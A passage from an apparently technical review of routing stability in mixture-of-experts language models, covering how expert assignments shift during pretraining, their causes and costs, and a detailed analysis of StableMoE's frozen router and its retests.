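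If FLAME-MoE's training had continued for trillions of tokens, a similar share of its routing choices might have changed, and agreement at what is now the midpoint would probably have been well below 70%. This is a guess based on another model with a different architecture.

Xu and colleagues consider their 550-million-parameter model largely converged because it was trained on roughly 60 tokens per parameter. OLMoE-1B-7B was trained on about 740 per parameter, and its routing was still changing after 40% of those tokens. A model's loss can level off while its routing is still changing.

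Results also disagree because routing settles at different rates in different layers, a difference that averages over layers hide. In OLMoE-1B-7B, routing settles slowly in layer 0 and quickly in the late layers. Dai and colleagues had a single MoE layer in the middle of the network, so their figures can't show differences between layers.

### Neurons keep changing inside the experts

The results above concern which experts the router picks. Zhou and colleagues (November 2026) looked inside the experts, using the importance scores described earlier. An expert's score for a domain is the sum of its neurons' scores.

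They tracked these scores across 34 pretraining checkpoints of OLMoE-1B-7B and seven of OpenMoE, using the same texts from 11 domains. They computed rank correlations between neighbouring checkpoints for each layer and domain, once for the experts and once for all the neurons in the layer.

| Rank correlation | OLMoE-1B-7B | OpenMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, neighbouring checkpoints (median) | 0.990 | 0.916 |
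| Neurons, neighbouring checkpoints (median) | 0.939 | 0.842 |
| Neurons, first to last checkpoint | 0.337 | 0.450 |

Between neighbouring checkpoints, the ranking of experts hardly changes. The ranking of neurons is less stable than that of experts in 99.4% of the OLMoE comparisons and 76.1% of the OpenMoE ones. Over the whole run, the changes in neuron ranking add up until the first ranking only weakly predicts the last. The first OLMoE checkpoint in this study is at 20 billion tokens, when up to 60% of assignments already matched the final model's.

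The fair comparison is between 0.990 and 0.939, which are much closer than 0.990 and 0.337. The 0.990 figure describes one step between checkpoints, while 0.337 describes the whole run, so comparing those two doesn't show that experts stay the same while their contents turn over.

If the changes in different intervals were independent, the correlations between neighbouring checkpoints would approximately multiply. Over OLMoE's 33 intervals, the neuron correlation would then fall to about 0.13. The actual value is higher, at 0.337, so some changes must reverse or some neurons must stay important throughout. Under the same assumption, the expert correlation would fall to about 0.71 in OLMoE-1B-7B and to about 0.59 over OpenMoE's six intervals. The true values may well be higher, as they are for neurons. But near-perfect agreement between neighbouring checkpoints doesn't guarantee that an expert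 important for mathematics early in training is still important for it at the end.

The gap between experts and neurons also arises partly because an expert's importance is a sum over many neurons, so increases in some largely cancel decreases in others.

To check that the neuron changes weren't just noise from the choice of texts, Zhou and colleagues measured them in OLMoE-1B-7B on two separate sets of documents. For the largest 1% of changes, the two measurements matched on whether a neuron had gained or lost importance 89% of the time. Over all changes, they matched 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

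They also tested whether the high-scoring neurons matter in the finished models. When they disabled the 10% of neurons with the highest scores for code, the share of HumanEval programming problems that OLMoE's instruction-tuned model solved fell from 37.2% to zero. Disabling the 10% with the lowest scores across all domains reduced it only to 34.2%. The ranking evidently identifies neurons the model depends on, at least at the end of training.

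It is less clear whether neurons reorganize independently of routing. Zhou and colleagues selected cases in which at most 5% of the routing load moved between experts but the neuron correlation was below 0.90. They found 240 in OLMoE-1B-7B and 27 in OpenMoE, of which 209 and 22 met both conditions again when remeasured on new text. Most of the change in these cases came from importance moving between neurons within the same expert, and less came from importance moving between experts.

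This rules out changes in how many tokens the experts receive as the main cause, but not changes in which tokens they receive. Different tokens activate different neurons, so the importance ranking of an expert's neurons would shift even if its parameters stayed the same.

The neuron study shows that the computation inside experts keeps changing while their overall importance looks steady. It is not yet known how much of this change comes from new inputs and how much from new parameters.

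### What happens to an early label

If someone examines OLMoE-1B-7B after 20 billion tokens of pretraining and labels an expert as handling Python code, that label could become inaccurate in several ways by the end of pretraining.

The router may have stopped sending the expert some of its tokens. Even in the most stable layers, about three of the eight experts chosen for a token at that stage are different by the end. A token's leading expert, the one with the largest gate weight, is not always more stable than the full set. In OLMoE-1B-7B it settles more slowly than the set, but in FLAME-MoE it agrees with the final model more often, so it may be safer to label there.

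Even if an expert keeps receiving the same tokens, an earlier label for it may be out of date in its details. A broad label such as "important for code" depends on the expert's total contribution, which changes slowly between checkpoints, but a narrow label such as "closes brackets" depends on particular neurons, whose importance Zhou and colleagues saw rise and fall. Someone who listed the expert's most important neurons for code at 20 billion tokens would probably have to replace much of the list by the end of pretraining.

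Some properties of an early checkpoint persist, though. Zhou and colleagues identified the most important neurons for each domain and compared the sets. After 20 billion tokens, two samples of text from the same domain already shared far more of these neurons than samples from different domains did, and this remained true for the rest of training. The model separates domains such as code and medicine early, and this separation is more stable than the set of neurons that produces it.

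None of these studies wrote labels at an early checkpoint and scored them on a later one. Kang and colleagues came closest. For each expert in FLAME-MoE's final layer, they took the two tokens most specialized to it at the end of training and measured how often the router had sent those tokens to it at earlier checkpoints. The shares mostly rose over time, though some experts specialized early and others developed less steadily.

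That is evidence that token-level roles form gradually, but the method is biased towards a rising curve. Tokens chosen because they score highest at the last checkpoint will tend to have scored lower before, even if the scores fluctuate without a trend. Testing whether an early label lasts requires choosing the tokens that an expert specialized in at, say, 10% of training and measuring how many it still receives at the end. This would probably give a less favourable curve.

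Labels for groups of experts have the same problem. In the final layer of FLAME-MoE's largest model, the strongest link between two experts, measured as the chance that the router picks one when it has picked the other, rose from 0.51 at 10% of pretraining to 0.70 at the end. Groupings became sharper in the deeper layers and changed less in the shallow ones. An early label for a single expert is therefore most likely to last in the deeper layers, where assignments settle first, but an early record of which experts are picked together would need updating there.

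## Why do assignments move, and does the movement do harm?

An assignment changes when an unchosen expert's score overtakes a chosen expert's. Several parts of training change these scores at once. Some researchers blame changing assignments for slow learning, while others worry that assignments stop changing too soon.

### The router and the experts learn together

Each row r_i of the router's matrix belongs to one expert, and the score of expert i is the dot product of r_i and the hidden state x. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, work out what happens when the router sends a token to expert i. The prediction error changes both the expert's row and the expert's own input weights along the same direction, that of the token's hidden state:

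$$\nabla_{r_i}\mathcal{L} = \gamma_i\, x, \qquad \nabla_{w_{i,k}}\mathcal{L} = \delta_{i,k}\, x$$

Here w_{i,k} is the input weight vector of neuron k in expert i, and γ_i and δ_{i,k} are scalars that can be positive or negative. Over many steps, the row and the neurons' input weights both become weighted sums of the hidden states the expert has processed.

An update on one token also changes the scores of other tokens. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the row changes by −ηγ_i x, so the score of another token with hidden state x′ changes by −ηγ_i (x · x′). The scores of tokens with similar hidden states therefore rise or fall together, and a token can switch experts because of an update on different text.

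Ahrac and colleagues tested how much of what a router learns is an average of the tokens each expert receives. They replaced the router's learned rows with running averages of the hidden states each expert had received, and trained a model of about a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. Its training perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 15.40, against 15.01 with a learned router. The averages therefore recover much of what a router learns, and when they are used for routing, assignments shift whenever the averages change.

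The coupling also steadies assignments, because an expert that helps with a token scores higher on similar tokens and then trains on them. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, Ahrac and colleagues found that a higher score correlated with a stronger response from the chosen expert's neurons. The link is looser than the equations suggest. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, rescales updates and so doesn't guarantee that rows and neurons line up. Chosen experts responded more strongly than unchosen ones in every OLMoE layer, but in DeepSeek, for one of the two sets of input weights, this held in only 22 of 40 layers.

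### Inputs shift under a fixed router

Training also changes the hidden states that reach the router, but only some of those changes matter. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, split each hidden state into a part that the router's matrix can pick up and a perpendicular remainder that has no effect on the scores:

$$x = x_{\text{vis}} + x_{\text{blind}}, \qquad W_r\, x_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

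OLMoE-1B-7B has 64 experts per layer and hidden states with 2,048 dimensions, so at most 64 independent directions can affect a layer's routing. A hidden state could change a lot in the other 1,984 directions without changing the assignment, while a small change along one of the 64 could change which experts are chosen.

Routing relies on a few large values. Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the top-scoring expert using only the 2% of dimensions with the largest average magnitude. In OLMoE, that meant about 40 dimensions, and the classifier was right roughly half the time. Across six finished models, accuracy ranged from 31% to 78% depending on the layer, while a random 2% of dimensions never gave more than 6%. If training shifts the values of a few of the largest dimensions, it could change many assignments at once. Ye and colleagues call these dimensions "causally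 sufficient" for routing, which is too strong because the classifier gets about half of OLMoE's choices wrong.

### Load balancing pushes on every token

The load-balancing loss changes scores for reasons that have nothing to do with what a token means. For one token in a batch of B tokens, its gradient with respect to the score of expert j is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{LB}}}{\partial h_j} = \frac{N}{B}\; p_j \Big( f_j - \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, p_i \Big)$$

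The sum is the average load of the experts, weighted by how much the router favours each for this token. Training lowers the scores of experts whose load is above this average and raises the scores of those below it.

The earlier token had probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If the four experts handle 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the load, the average load weighted by those probabilities is 34.9%. Only expert 1 is above that average, so the load-balancing loss lowers its router score and raises the other three, with expert 3 rising slightly faster than expert 2. If the loads stayed the same and the prediction loss didn't push back, expert 3 would eventually take expert 2's place.

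Every row of the router's matrix thus gets a push from every token, including tokens that never reach its expert. Ahrac and colleagues compared two models that started from the same parameters. One used the balancing loss. The other added a bias to each expert's score and nudged it up when the expert was underused, so that no balancing gradient reached the router. In the three layers they checked, the average cosine similarity between rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with the biases. (The first model also had a penalty on the size of the scores, so balancing wasn't quite the only difference.)

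They conclude that similar rows leave the router less information for telling experts apart, but this doesn't follow from the similarity alone. A component shared by all rows shifts every expert's score equally, so it doesn't change the routing. The rows could have a large shared component while the differences between them stayed as big as before.

Biases don't keep assignments still either. Raising one expert's bias can pull in nearly tied tokens from all over the training text at once.

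### Small gaps and knock-on effects

Top-k selection turns these gradual score changes into abrupt changes in assignment. If no score moves by more than ε, a token keeps the same experts as long as the gap between the lowest chosen score and the highest rejected score is greater than 2ε. The same update can therefore leave most tokens with the same experts while reassigning those near a tie.

Close scores may be more common when there are more experts to choose from. When Sakthivel and colleagues reduced the weights of finished models to 4-bit precision, an average of 0.53 of the eight experts chosen per token changed in OLMoE-1B-7B, and 0.80 changed in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has twice as many experts per layer. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

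A flip in one layer also changes the input to the next. Ye and colleagues split the hidden state into a part that drives routing at the current layer and a part that can't affect it. The second part predicted the next layer's top expert 65% to 75% of the time, against about 35% for the first. They propose that experts turn the information in the second part into the signal for the next router. If so, a different expert would leave a different signal.

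The quantization experiments fit this account. Lowering the precision of only the first two of OLMoE's 16 layers produced a Jaccard distance of 0.063, more than half of the 0.114 from lowering all 16. But disturbances don't necessarily keep growing with depth, and deeper layers settled sooner in the pretraining measurements.

### The case that movement wastes training

Dai and colleagues make the simplest argument that the movement does harm. Suppose a token goes to expert A for the first half of training and to expert B for the second half. Each expert is trained on the token for only half the run. The finished model uses only expert B for that token, so part of the training on it is lost.

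They support this by freezing the routing after the first tenth of training, which lowered validation perplexity by 0.63 in BASE Layer and by 0.20 in their own design. Freezing also introduced a different kind of router, so the gain may not come from stable routing alone.

The argument fits models that use one expert per token much better than models that use eight, because replacing one of eight experts leaves the other seven in place. It also treats everything expert A learned from the token as wasted, although much of it may help with similar tokens that are still routed to A.

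Xu and colleagues offer a mathematical version. At training step t, let g_t(θ) be the gradient that the experts receive when the router has parameters θ. They compare the actual router θ_t with an ideal one, θ*, and add up the differences:

$$E_{\text{opt}} = \sum_t \big\| g_t(\theta_t) - g_t(\theta^*) \big\|$$

On this view, every training step with an imperfect router moves the experts in a slightly wrong direction, and the errors accumulate. The remedy is to obtain θ* first and keep it fixed while training the experts.

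The weak point is the assumption that a single ideal router stays ideal throughout. Renumbering the experts and their rows doesn't change the output, so a layer with N experts has at least N! equally good routers. E_opt depends on which of them we call ideal, so a run could score badly against one and perfectly against another.

The best router also depends on the experts. At the start of training, the experts are random and have no specialties to match tokens to. Later, as the coupling equations show, each row of the router and its expert have been trained on the same tokens. A router that suits the finished experts may therefore suit the half-trained ones poorly. Fixing the router's parameters also wouldn't guarantee fixed assignments, because the hidden states keep changing. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by computing routes directly from the text.

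Another problem is that the formula adds up the sizes of the differences and ignores their directions, so deviations that cancel over a hundred steps count as much as deviations that all point the same way. E_opt therefore describes how different two training runs would become, but not how much worse one of them would be.

Xu and colleagues' own results suggest that stable routing isn't enough. One of their comparison models assigned tokens to experts using a fixed table, and its gradients still had large spikes. They attribute such spikes to unstable routing, but a fixed table never changes, so these spikes must have another cause. When they trained a larger model using routes copied from a 550-million-parameter one, it did about as well as with ordinary training. The quality of fixed routes seems to matter at least as much as their stability.

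### Randomizing the router early and late

Xu and colleagues also tested sensitivity to routing directly, by replacing the router's output with random values at several stages of training and measuring the loss and the size of the gradients. Doing so after 1,000 training steps did little harm, but at later stages it caused loss spikes and severe instability.

This is good evidence that experts become less interchangeable as training goes on, but weaker evidence that early movement does harm. Xu and colleagues argue that, early in training, changing assignments keep experts from specializing. But random routing would do little damage to a barely trained model even if its assignments had never moved, because its experts haven't learned much yet. Taken at face value, the experiment shows that a wrong route does the least damage in the period when assignments move most.

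Random routing is also a more extreme change than ordinary fluctuation late in training, because it can send a token to the expert ranked 60th of 64, whereas late fluctuation mostly swaps experts with similar scores.

### What changed routes cost a finished model

Sakthivel and colleagues (August 2026) measured the harm from those smaller exchanges. Reducing OLMoE-1B-7B to 4-bit precision, which nearly always exchanged the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts, raised the average prediction loss from 2.277 to 2.363. To find out how much of the increase came from routing, they ran the full-precision model with the 4-bit model's expert choices.

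| Weights | Expert choices | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | Full precision | 2.2767 |
| Full precision | 4-bit | 2.2790 |
| 4-bit | 4-bit | 2.3633 |

The changed choices accounted for only 2.7% of the increase. As a check, they forced the full-precision model to follow its own recorded choices, and the loss was identical to the baseline.

Weights damaged by quantization evidently caused both the routing changes and most of the increase in loss. Across 16 quantization settings, routing changes and loss rose together with a correlation of 0.91, which alone would have suggested that the routing changes did the harm. But keeping the routers at full precision reduced the routing changes and made the loss slightly worse.

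They describe the experts as "substitutable rather than specialized". The experiment supports the narrower claim that a token's eighth- and ninth-ranked experts can usually replace each other. Random routing shows what happens with less careful substitutions. The replay also covers only one model, and averaging over all tokens could hide a few for which the choice of expert mattered a lot.

The study's main limitation is that it perturbs a finished model. It measures how a flip affects the next prediction, but during training a flip also changes which expert learns from the token, and that effect could build up over thousands of steps.

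### The opposite worry

*Ban&Pick* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that routing settles too early. In this account, routing patterns form while the experts are still undertrained, and the balancing loss limits how often the router can use any one expert. The experts keep improving for most of the run, and some become exceptionally good at mathematics or code, but the router still uses them about as often as it did before they improved.

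As evidence, they looked for experts whose removal greatly changed a finished model's output, and made the router use them more. When such an expert ranked ninth to 16th for a token, it replaced the lowest-weighted of the chosen experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score over five runs of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 80.67% to 85.33%, or seven more correct answers out of 150. When they forced the experts in regardless of rank, the score fell.

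So swapping experts near the cutoff can matter if the right expert comes in. This doesn't show that early settling caused the problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they only adjusted finished models and couldn't afford to repeat pretraining with different routing. Saying that usage freezes early is also an overstatement, since even OLMoE's steadiest layers still had about a fifth of their choices to change after 40% of pretraining. An expert could be underused simply because the balancing loss was active to the end.

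### Are the settled choices good ones?

*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the router on verified correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to hard mathematics problems. For each token, the study kept the model fixed and compared the router's own choice of experts in one layer with 32 random alternatives drawn from the router's 32 highest-scoring experts. An alternative counted as better if it raised the probability the model assigned to the next token of the correct solution.

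The choice of route hardly mattered for most tokens. For 78.7% of tokens, the alternative routes gave the right continuation an average probability above 90%, and the best route beat the router's by only 0.2 percentage points in the final layer. But 6.9% of tokens were "fragile", meaning that the average was 50% or less. For these tokens, the router's choice gave the right continuation a probability of 40.2%, while the best of the 33 routes gave it 60.6%. The router chose the best route for only 0.8% of fragile tokens, compared with the 3% expected from picking at random.

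These figures make the router look worse than it is. The best of 33 routes, picked with hindsight, will beat almost any single route. And since the alternatives are random variations on the router's choice, that choice tends to rank near the middle and is rarely the best or the worst. It ranked in the top ten 36.7% of the time, slightly above the 30.3% expected by chance. On fragile tokens, the router does about as well as a random choice among the options it scores highly. OLMoE-1B-7B's router did somewhat better, choosing the best route on 6.4% of fragile tokens.

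Yoon and colleagues trace the weakness to the training signal. If C is the prediction loss on a token and the gate weights g_j add up to 1 over the chosen experts, the gradient for a chosen expert's score is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial h_j} = g_j\; \nabla_y C \cdot \big( E_j(x) - y \big)$$

and for an unchosen expert it is zero. A chosen expert's score rises if its output is more helpful than the layer's combined output y. An unchosen expert never runs, so training can't discover that it would have done better. In models such as OLMoE that apply the softmax before selection, unchosen scores do receive a gradient, but it carries no information about what those experts would have produced.

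Movement can therefore be useful, because sending a token near a tie to the ninth expert for a while gives the router a chance to learn whether that expert is better. If routing froze before such comparisons, the model would keep its early assignments, however arbitrary they were.

### When a flip matters

At the moment when expert b overtakes expert a, their scores are equal, and so are their gate weights. Call that weight p. The layer's output then jumps by

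$$\Delta y = p\,\big( E_b(x) - E_a(x) \big)$$

The jump is large only if the two experts have substantial gate weights and would produce different outputs for the token. The gradient an expert receives from a token is also proportional to its gate weight, so a flip between low-weight experts moves little gradient from one to the other.

This partly reconciles the evidence. In BASE Layer, each token has only one expert, so when the assignment changes, the token loses everything its old expert had learned about it. In OLMoE-1B-7B, each token has eight experts, and most flips replace the least important one. E_a and E_b have had little time to diverge early in training but may differ a lot by the end, which fits the results of random routing.

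The formula covers one flip at a tie. Between distant checkpoints, many flips can add up until a token has lost its most important experts, and the same jump matters more for a fragile token than for one the model would predict correctly anyway. A more direct test, which none of these studies has tried, would run a late pretraining checkpoint with the expert choices recorded from an earlier one, similar to what Sakthivel and colleagues did with the 4-bit model. The rise in loss would show how much the later model depends on the routing changes made in between.

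## How does StableMoE freeze the router, and what does that gain?

StableMoE trains the router for the first tenth of training, copies its choices into a much smaller router that receives only the token itself, and then freezes the small router. Dai and colleagues proposed it in 2022 as a fix for routing fluctuation. It beat the other MoE designs they tried, but in their own ablation freezing reduced perplexity by only about 1%, and most later retests found an even smaller gain.

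Once frozen, the small router always picks the same expert for a given token, because its choice depends only on the token's identity and not on the token's changing hidden state.

### Stage 1: learning the routes and copying them

In the language models, stage 1 lasts for 6,000 of 60,000 steps. Each expert i has a learned vector r_i, called its centroid, which does the same job as a row of the router's matrix. For a token with hidden state x, the layer computes

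$$s_i = r_i \cdot x, \qquad a = \arg\max_i s_i, \qquad y = \sigma(s_a)\, E_a(x)$$

Greedy assignment sends the token to the expert with the highest score, regardless of how many other tokens that expert receives. The layer multiplies the expert's output by the gate weight σ(s_a) and adds the result back to x. The sigmoid σ turns a score of 2 into a gate weight of 0.88 and a score of −2 into 0.12, regardless of the other experts' scores.

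Greedy assignment could crowd a few experts, so stage 1 adds a balance loss:

$$L_{\text{bal}} = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{n_i - \bar n}{\bar n} \sum_{t \in A_i} \sigma(s_{t,i})$$

A_i is the set of tokens that went to expert i, n_i is their number, n̄ is the average per expert, and α is 0.3. Suppose four experts share 100 tokens, so n̄ is 25. An expert with 40 tokens has a factor (n_i − n̄)/n̄ of 0.6, and training lowers its scores. An expert with 10 tokens has a factor of −0.6, and training raises its scores. The Switch Transformer loss gives a gradient to every expert's score for every token, but this loss gives one only to the score of the expert the token went to. An expert with no tokens therefore gets no gradient from this loss.

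Meanwhile, the small router learns to imitate these choices. It has its own embedding d(w), a vector of 50 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens w in the vocabulary, and its own centroid c_i for each expert. That adds about 2.5 million parameters. Its scores and its loss for one token are

$$\hat s_i = c_i \cdot d(w), \qquad L_{\text{dis}} = -\log \frac{e^{\hat s_a}}{\sum_{j} e^{\hat s_j}}$$

This is the standard classification loss, with the main router's choice a as the correct label. Suppose the main router sends "bank" to expert 7 in 70% of contexts and to expert 3 in the rest. The small router minimizes this loss by giving expert 7 a probability of 70%, and once frozen it will send "bank" to expert 7 every time.

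Stage 1 minimizes the sum of the prediction loss, the balance loss and this distillation loss.

### Stage 2: a frozen choice with a learned weight

For the remaining 54,000 steps, d and c stay fixed, and the layer computes

$$\hat a = \arg\max_i\; c_i \cdot d(w), \qquad y = \sigma(r_{\hat a} \cdot x)\, E_{\hat a}(x)$$

The small router picks the expert, but the gate weight is still computed from the original centroid and the current hidden state, which both keep changing. If the fixed expert is unhelpful in some context, its gate weight can fall towards zero, and the token passes through the layer almost unchanged. The expert also receives the full hidden state, so its output depends on context even though its selection doesn't.

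Stage 2 uses only the prediction loss. The frozen router also assigns tokens to experts at inference, so each token goes to the expert that trained on it for the last 90% of the run.

The switch between stages may be abrupt, since every token the two routers assign differently changes experts at once. Dai and colleagues don't report how often the two assignments match. Dropping the balance loss also lets word frequencies determine the load on each expert. With 32 experts, an even share is 3.1% of tokens, and a word as common as "the" can exceed that by itself.

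### Results on small models

These are small models from 2022. The base model has the same layout as the BASE Layer model in the fluctuation measurements, with 32 experts in a single MoE layer, and has 578 million parameters. The large one has 64 experts in its single MoE layer and about 3.6 billion parameters. (Each expert is a stack of three feed-forward sublayers in the base model and six in the large one.)

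Dai and colleagues also trained models to translate nine languages into English. These models had two MoE layers of 32 experts each, and stage 1 took 30,000 of their 352,000 training steps.

The table gives validation perplexity (lower is better) and average BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations (higher is better). All the MoE models in a column have the same number of parameters. Hash Layer assigns tokens to experts using a fixed random lookup table.

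| Model | Base perplexity | Large perplexity | Translation BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 23.02 | 18.86 | 28.31 |
| Switch Transformer | 19.79 | 16.62 | 29.70 |
| BASE Layer | 20.04 | 16.36 | 30.16 |
| Hash Layer | 19.63 | 16.37 | 29.94 |
| StableMoE | 19.28 | 16.22 | 30.32 |

StableMoE comes first in every column, but it beats the next-best design by only 1.8% in the base setting and 0.9% in the large one. In translation, BASE Layer did better on three of the nine languages (Romanian, Hindi and Turkish). Dai and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so a gap of 0.14 in perplexity could be noise.

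StableMoE's lead over BASE Layer looks more impressive at other expert counts. StableMoE with 16 experts outperformed BASE Layer with 32, and with 32 experts it roughly matched BASE Layer with 64. StableMoE also reached a given perplexity in less training time than any other MoE design in the comparison.

Hash Layer uses random routes that never change, and in the table it does slightly better on validation text than Switch Transformer, which learns its routes throughout training. Either steady routes help about as much as well-chosen ones, or the choice of expert doesn't matter much in models like these.

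### How much of the gain comes from freezing?

Dai and colleagues ran two ablations in the base setting. They added a frozen word-embedding router to BASE Layer after 6,000 steps, and trained StableMoE without freezing its router.

| Routing learned by | Never frozen | Frozen after 6,000 steps | Gain from freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASE Layer | 20.04 | 19.41 | 0.63 |
| StableMoE | 19.48 | 19.28 | 0.20 |

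StableMoE beats all three rivals even without freezing. Of its 0.76 lead over BASE Layer, 0.56 comes from how it learns its routes in stage 1 and 0.20 from freezing them. If we instead start from BASE Layer and add freezing first, freezing accounts for 0.63 and route learning for the remaining 0.13. The two improvements overlap, so no single figure measures the effect of stable routing.

The 0.20 gain is the better estimate of how much freezing helps an ordinary learned router. In BASE Layer, freezing also ends the auction, so the 0.63 gain may partly come from tokens no longer being sent to second-choice experts.

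Even the 0.20 difference reflects several changes, because stage 2 of StableMoE fixes the routes, drops the balance loss and stops using context to choose experts. Dropping the balance loss probably helps prediction and ignoring context probably hurts it, so the effect of fixed routes alone could be larger or smaller than 0.20. A run that dropped the balance loss at step 6,000 but kept training the router would have helped to separate these effects.

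### When to freeze, and with what kind of router

The next ablation varied the length of stage 1 and the design of the small router. Some versions replaced the word embeddings with a convolutional network (CNN) or a small Transformer, which both consider surrounding tokens.

| Small router | Steps before freezing | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 6,000 | 19.28 |
| Word embeddings | 15,000 | 19.34 |
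| Word embeddings | 30,000 | 19.41 |
| None, never frozen | – | 19.48 |
| CNN | 15,000 | 19.39 |
| 1-layer Transformer | 15,000 | 19.42 |
| 2-layer Transformer | 15,000 | 19.38 |
| 3-layer Transformer | 15,000 | 19.65 |

Perplexity rises steadily as the router is frozen later, and is highest in the model that never froze it. I find this pattern more convincing than any single difference, since four runs in the predicted order are less likely to be due to chance.

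Freezing the router at 6,000 steps also prevents many later routing changes. In BASE Layer, over 40% of tokens had not settled on an expert by step 12,000, and freezing improved perplexity there too, so the later changes can't have helped much.

This study didn't test a stage 1 shorter than 6,000 steps, so the best time to freeze may be even earlier. Hash Layer fixes its routes from the first step and reached only 19.63, but those routes are random and it has no learned gate weight.

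Routers that use context did no better than word embeddings. Dai and colleagues suggest that a single correct answer out of 32 carries too little information to train a complex router. But the CNN and the two smaller Transformers came within 0.08 of word embeddings, which is too close to rank them with only one run each.

The last ablation varied the position of the MoE layer. The model scored 19.28 with the layer in the middle of the network, 19.55 with it after the last block, and 22.82 with it before the first block, which is hardly better than the dense model. Before the first block, no attention layer has added information from other tokens, so both the choice of expert and the expert's input lack context. The middle position works much better even though the expert is still chosen from the token alone, probably because the experts there receive hidden states that include context.

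Splitting the stack into three MoE layers spread through the network gave 20.56, worse than BASE Layer with its single stack. StableMoE may therefore work less well in current models, which usually have MoE layers throughout. But the test covered only StableMoE, so it doesn't show whether the same change would have worsened other routers' results as much.

### Retests by other groups

Several later papers used StableMoE as a comparison. The most careful is *Tight Clusters Make Specialized Experts* (2025), which averages results over five runs. Its models have about 220 million parameters and select two of 16 experts. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, StableMoE lowered perplexity from 35.48 with an ordinary learned router to 35.33 in one architecture (0.4%), and from 38.27 to 38.04 in another (0.6%).

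*S2MoE* (2025) compared StableMoE with a learned router in small four-layer models, and which did better depended on the dataset. With two experts per token, StableMoE was slightly better on WikiText-103 (29.97 against 30.16, where lower is better) and slightly worse on the One Billion Word corpus (58.25 against 58.00).

*CompeteSMoE* (2024) reports that StableMoE did worse than a learned router in three of four comparisons on WikiText-103. This result is weaker evidence because the paper describes StableMoE as training only the router in the first stage and only the experts in the second, when StableMoE actually trains the experts in both stages. If the code followed this description, the experiments tested a different method.

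Xu and colleagues also reran StableMoE when they tested Grouter on their 550-million-parameter model, again setting stage 1 to 10% of training. They name a learned router with two extra penalties as the strongest existing method in that comparison, so StableMoE didn't come first there either.

### Grouter's objections

Xu and colleagues share the aim of separating routing from the rest of training, but they have three complaints about how StableMoE does it.

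They argue that training on prediction, balance and distillation at once ties the model's performance more tightly to its routing and makes training volatile. The distillation loss can hardly do this, because it depends on the small router's parameters and on the main router's choice, which is a discrete label that passes no gradient back. It affects the rest of the model only through gradient clipping, which limits the combined size of all the updates.

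Xu and colleagues describe the loss as a divergence between the two routers' score distributions, which could let a gradient reach the main router. The published formula is different and gives the main router no gradient. The results don't suggest volatile training either, since the model that stayed in stage 1 for all 60,000 steps beat Switch Transformer, BASE Layer and Hash Layer.

The small router has to imitate a main router that is still changing, which should make it a poor copy. Without figures for how often the two routers agree, we can't tell how poor. A longer stage 1 would give the small router more time and a steadier target, but perplexity got worse as stage 1 grew. For word embeddings, then, any improvement in the copy helped less than the stable training that the longer stage 1 replaced.

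The objection is stronger for complex routers. Freezing the three-layer Transformer router gave 19.65, which is worse than not freezing it. Grouter instead copies a finished model, and learns from the scores of all the experts rather than only the highest-scoring one.

The remaining complaint, that the whole procedure has to start again if training collapses or the distillation fails, seems overstated. Stage 1 takes a tenth of the run, and if the distilled router turns out to be a bad copy, an engineer could keep the checkpoint and train a new small router on its routing choices. A collapse of the main model would waste a lot of compute, but that can happen in any MoE run.

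### What a fixed route tells an interpreter

Someone who wants to label StableMoE's experts can run all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary through the frozen router and record which expert handles each one. Unusually, this gives a complete table without any sample of text, and the table stays correct for the rest of pretraining.

Dai and colleagues list the most frequent tokens for 11 of the base model's 32 experts and describe what they have in common. Some of the entries are:

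| Expert | Some of its most frequent tokens | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | one, some, two, many, 2 | Numerals |
| 17 | government, state, country, law | Nouns about politics |
| 22 | right, high, free, important, big | Adjectives |
| 29 | ing, ed, er, es | Suffixes |
| 31 | and, or, when, while | Conjunctions |

The groups are recognizable, but some include words that don't fit. The numerals expert also gets "what" and "use", and the adjectives expert gets "business". The paper picked these 11 experts as representative, so the other 21 may be harder to describe.

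StableMoE's frozen word-embedding router is a clear table of tokens and their experts, but because the table is fixed, the choice of expert can't reflect meaning in context. The token "right" goes to expert 22 in "the right answer", "turn right" and "the right to vote". There can't be an expert for computer code either, because a word like "return" goes to the same expert in a program as in a letter. Xu and colleagues make this argument against fixed token tables in general, and it applies to StableMoE's table too.

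How much the missing context hurts performance is less clear. In a test of designs for Grouter's own small router, the model guided by the best version with attention had a validation loss of 3.318, against 3.359 for the best version without attention, a difference of about 4% in perplexity. But when Xu and colleagues left out information about token positions, the version with attention did slightly worse (3.367) than the best one without it, so context didn't help reliably.

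An auditor would also learn little from StableMoE's assignments. Anyone with the text can look up every route, so the routes add no information about what the model is doing with it. The gate weights and the experts' outputs do add information, but StableMoE leaves these free to change. A label such as "receives adjectives" is guaranteed to last through stage 2, but what expert 22 computes from those adjectives could change over the next 54,000 steps.

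Model builders have mostly not followed StableMoE. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024), published two years later with the same first author, uses a router that learns from hidden states throughout pretraining, with balance losses and no frozen stage.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a much larger model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, that still uses token-only routing in its first three MoE layers. A fixed function of the token's identity picks the experts there, and learned routers pick them in the other 58. Early layers are also where learned routes settled most slowly in OLMoE-1B-7B, and where hidden states have had the least chance to take in context, which a fixed table would ignore.

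## What other ways are there to hold routing steady during pretraining?

StableMoE lets a router learn for a tenth of training and then freezes a copy of its choices. Some methods fix every route before training begins, while others only steer or delay a router that keeps learning.

### Hashing the token

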